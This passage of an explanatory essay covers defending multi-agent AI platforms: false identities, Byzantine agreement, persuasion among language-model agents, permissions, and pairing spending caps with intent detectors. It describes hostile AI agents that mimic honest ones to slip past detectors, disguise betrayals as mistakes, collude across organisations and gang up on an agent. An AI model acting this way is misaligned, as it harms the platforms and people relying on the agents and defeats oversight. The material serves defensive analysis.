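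Stannat and colleagues point out that false identities can still profit together. If the attacker puts a hundred of them behind Ben's pipe, each can score 4, for a total of 400. A platform could prevent this by making them share the 4, so that whatever one uses, the others can't. The attacker could then take only about as much as it had contributed.

### Agreement despite traitors

Agents may also have to make a joint decision when some of them are hostile. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who can do anything. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

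With three generals, a single traitor makes it impossible to guarantee that the loyal generals agree. Suppose the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant claims the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which.

With four generals, each lieutenant can tell the other two what order he received and then follow the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants compare the same three orders and reach the same decision. In general, tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals, so fewer than a third can be traitors.

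In the Byzantine generals problem, a traitor gains nothing by modelling the others' beliefs, because the solution is proved to work whatever messages the traitor sends. The loyal generals don't have to identify the traitor either. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, a solution exists for any number of traitors.

This protection, called Byzantine fault tolerance, can require many messages. With unsigned messages, the original method needs nine to tolerate one traitor among four generals, 156 for two among seven, and 3,609 for three among ten.

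### Persuaded agents and unverifiable answers

In the Byzantine generals problem, a loyal general is one who follows the procedure, but he can still be wrong. Suppose ten agents vote on a supplier and only one is hostile. If it persuades six of the others before the vote, the procedure will correctly record seven votes for its choice. Treating those six as traitors doesn't help, because the group would then have seven traitors, and a group of ten can tolerate only three.

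This is a realistic danger for language models, given how often one stubborn agent changed others' answers in Abedini and colleagues' experiments. Collecting votes before any discussion would prevent that kind of persuasion, but it would also prevent the agents from correcting each other's honest mistakes.

Lamport and colleagues also want to prevent a few traitors from getting the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, but they don't try to define a bad plan. They argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option can be called bad. This argument is reasonable if each general has seen the enemy for himself, but not if all the loyal generals have read the same false report.

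The group can use the median for numerical answers. If five honest agents estimate that a delivery will take between 10 and 14 days, two liars can't move the median of all seven estimates outside that range. But if the honest agents all got their figures from a supplier that lied, the median will be wrong too. Voting is harder for a contract or a computer program, because two honest agents may write different versions and there may be no reliable way to tell which is better.

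The one-third limit also applies to parties, not accounts, so false identities can defeat the guarantee. Ko and colleagues add that when agents belong to different organisations, colluding agents may control enough votes to overrule the honest ones.

### Permissions and proofs for AI agents

An operator can limit the damage an AI agent can do by restricting which files it can open or by requiring a person to approve important actions. Each approval takes time, and a busy person may approve a harmful request because it comes from an agent with a good record.

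Permissions are harder to set for information than for money. Ko and colleagues describe a contractor that asks one company agent for the highest salary in a department and another for the name of its best-paid employee. Each answer may be harmless by itself, but together they reveal one person's salary. A spending cap can limit the total that several agents pay, but no simple sum shows how much someone can infer from several answers.

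Cryptographic proofs can show that an agent carried out a calculation as promised without revealing the data. According to Ko and colleagues, methods of this kind often take orders of magnitude more computing and communication. If a calculation took a thousand times longer, one second would become about 17 minutes. The proof also doesn't show that the data were true.

Privacy can make checking harder too. In another of Ko and colleagues' scenarios, medical agents analyse encrypted scans and return an encrypted prescription that only the patient can read. The patient could change the dose before passing the prescription to a pharmacy, and the agents couldn't help the pharmacy check it because they never saw the readable version.

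### Using limits and detectors together

An adversary that perfectly mimics an honest agent will get past an intent detector, but it still can't exceed a cap or collect money held in escrow. A detector is more useful against harms that such limits don't cover. When agents on Microsoft's platform turned against Charlie, there was no payment to withhold, and each agent was allowed to post. A limit on posts would have slowed the campaign, but it would also have slowed agents reporting a real danger.

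A detector can help a platform decide which agents to check. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, the detector flagged 90 of the 100 malicious agents and 495 honest ones. Suppose each agent does one job and every malicious agent cheats. If the platform checks all the flagged agents and a random tenth of the rest, it makes about 1,527 checks and catches 91 of the 100 cheats. The same number of checks made at random would catch about 15. Honest agents that the detector flagged would face an extra check, which is much better for them than expulsion.

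If the adversaries learned to look no more suspicious than honest agents, this policy would again catch about 15 in every 100. But an adversary that knew it looked harmless would face only a 10% chance of a check, instead of 15% under purely random checks. A total penalty of 14 would then deter gains of only up to 1.4, instead of 2.1.

Limits can also give a detector more evidence. An adversary that wants to steal 1,000 under a cap of 50 needs at least 20 thefts, and a pattern may emerge before it finishes.

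Evidence of intent can also make penalties fairer. If the platform could recognise honest mistakes, it could charge a careless agent for the damage and return the rest of its bond. An adversary would then try to make its betrayals look like mistakes. It would pay for the damage whenever the platform caught it, but if the platform checked only a fifth of jobs, the adversary could keep the proceeds of its betrayals in the rest. The platform would therefore need to check more of an agent's jobs after each supposed mistake.
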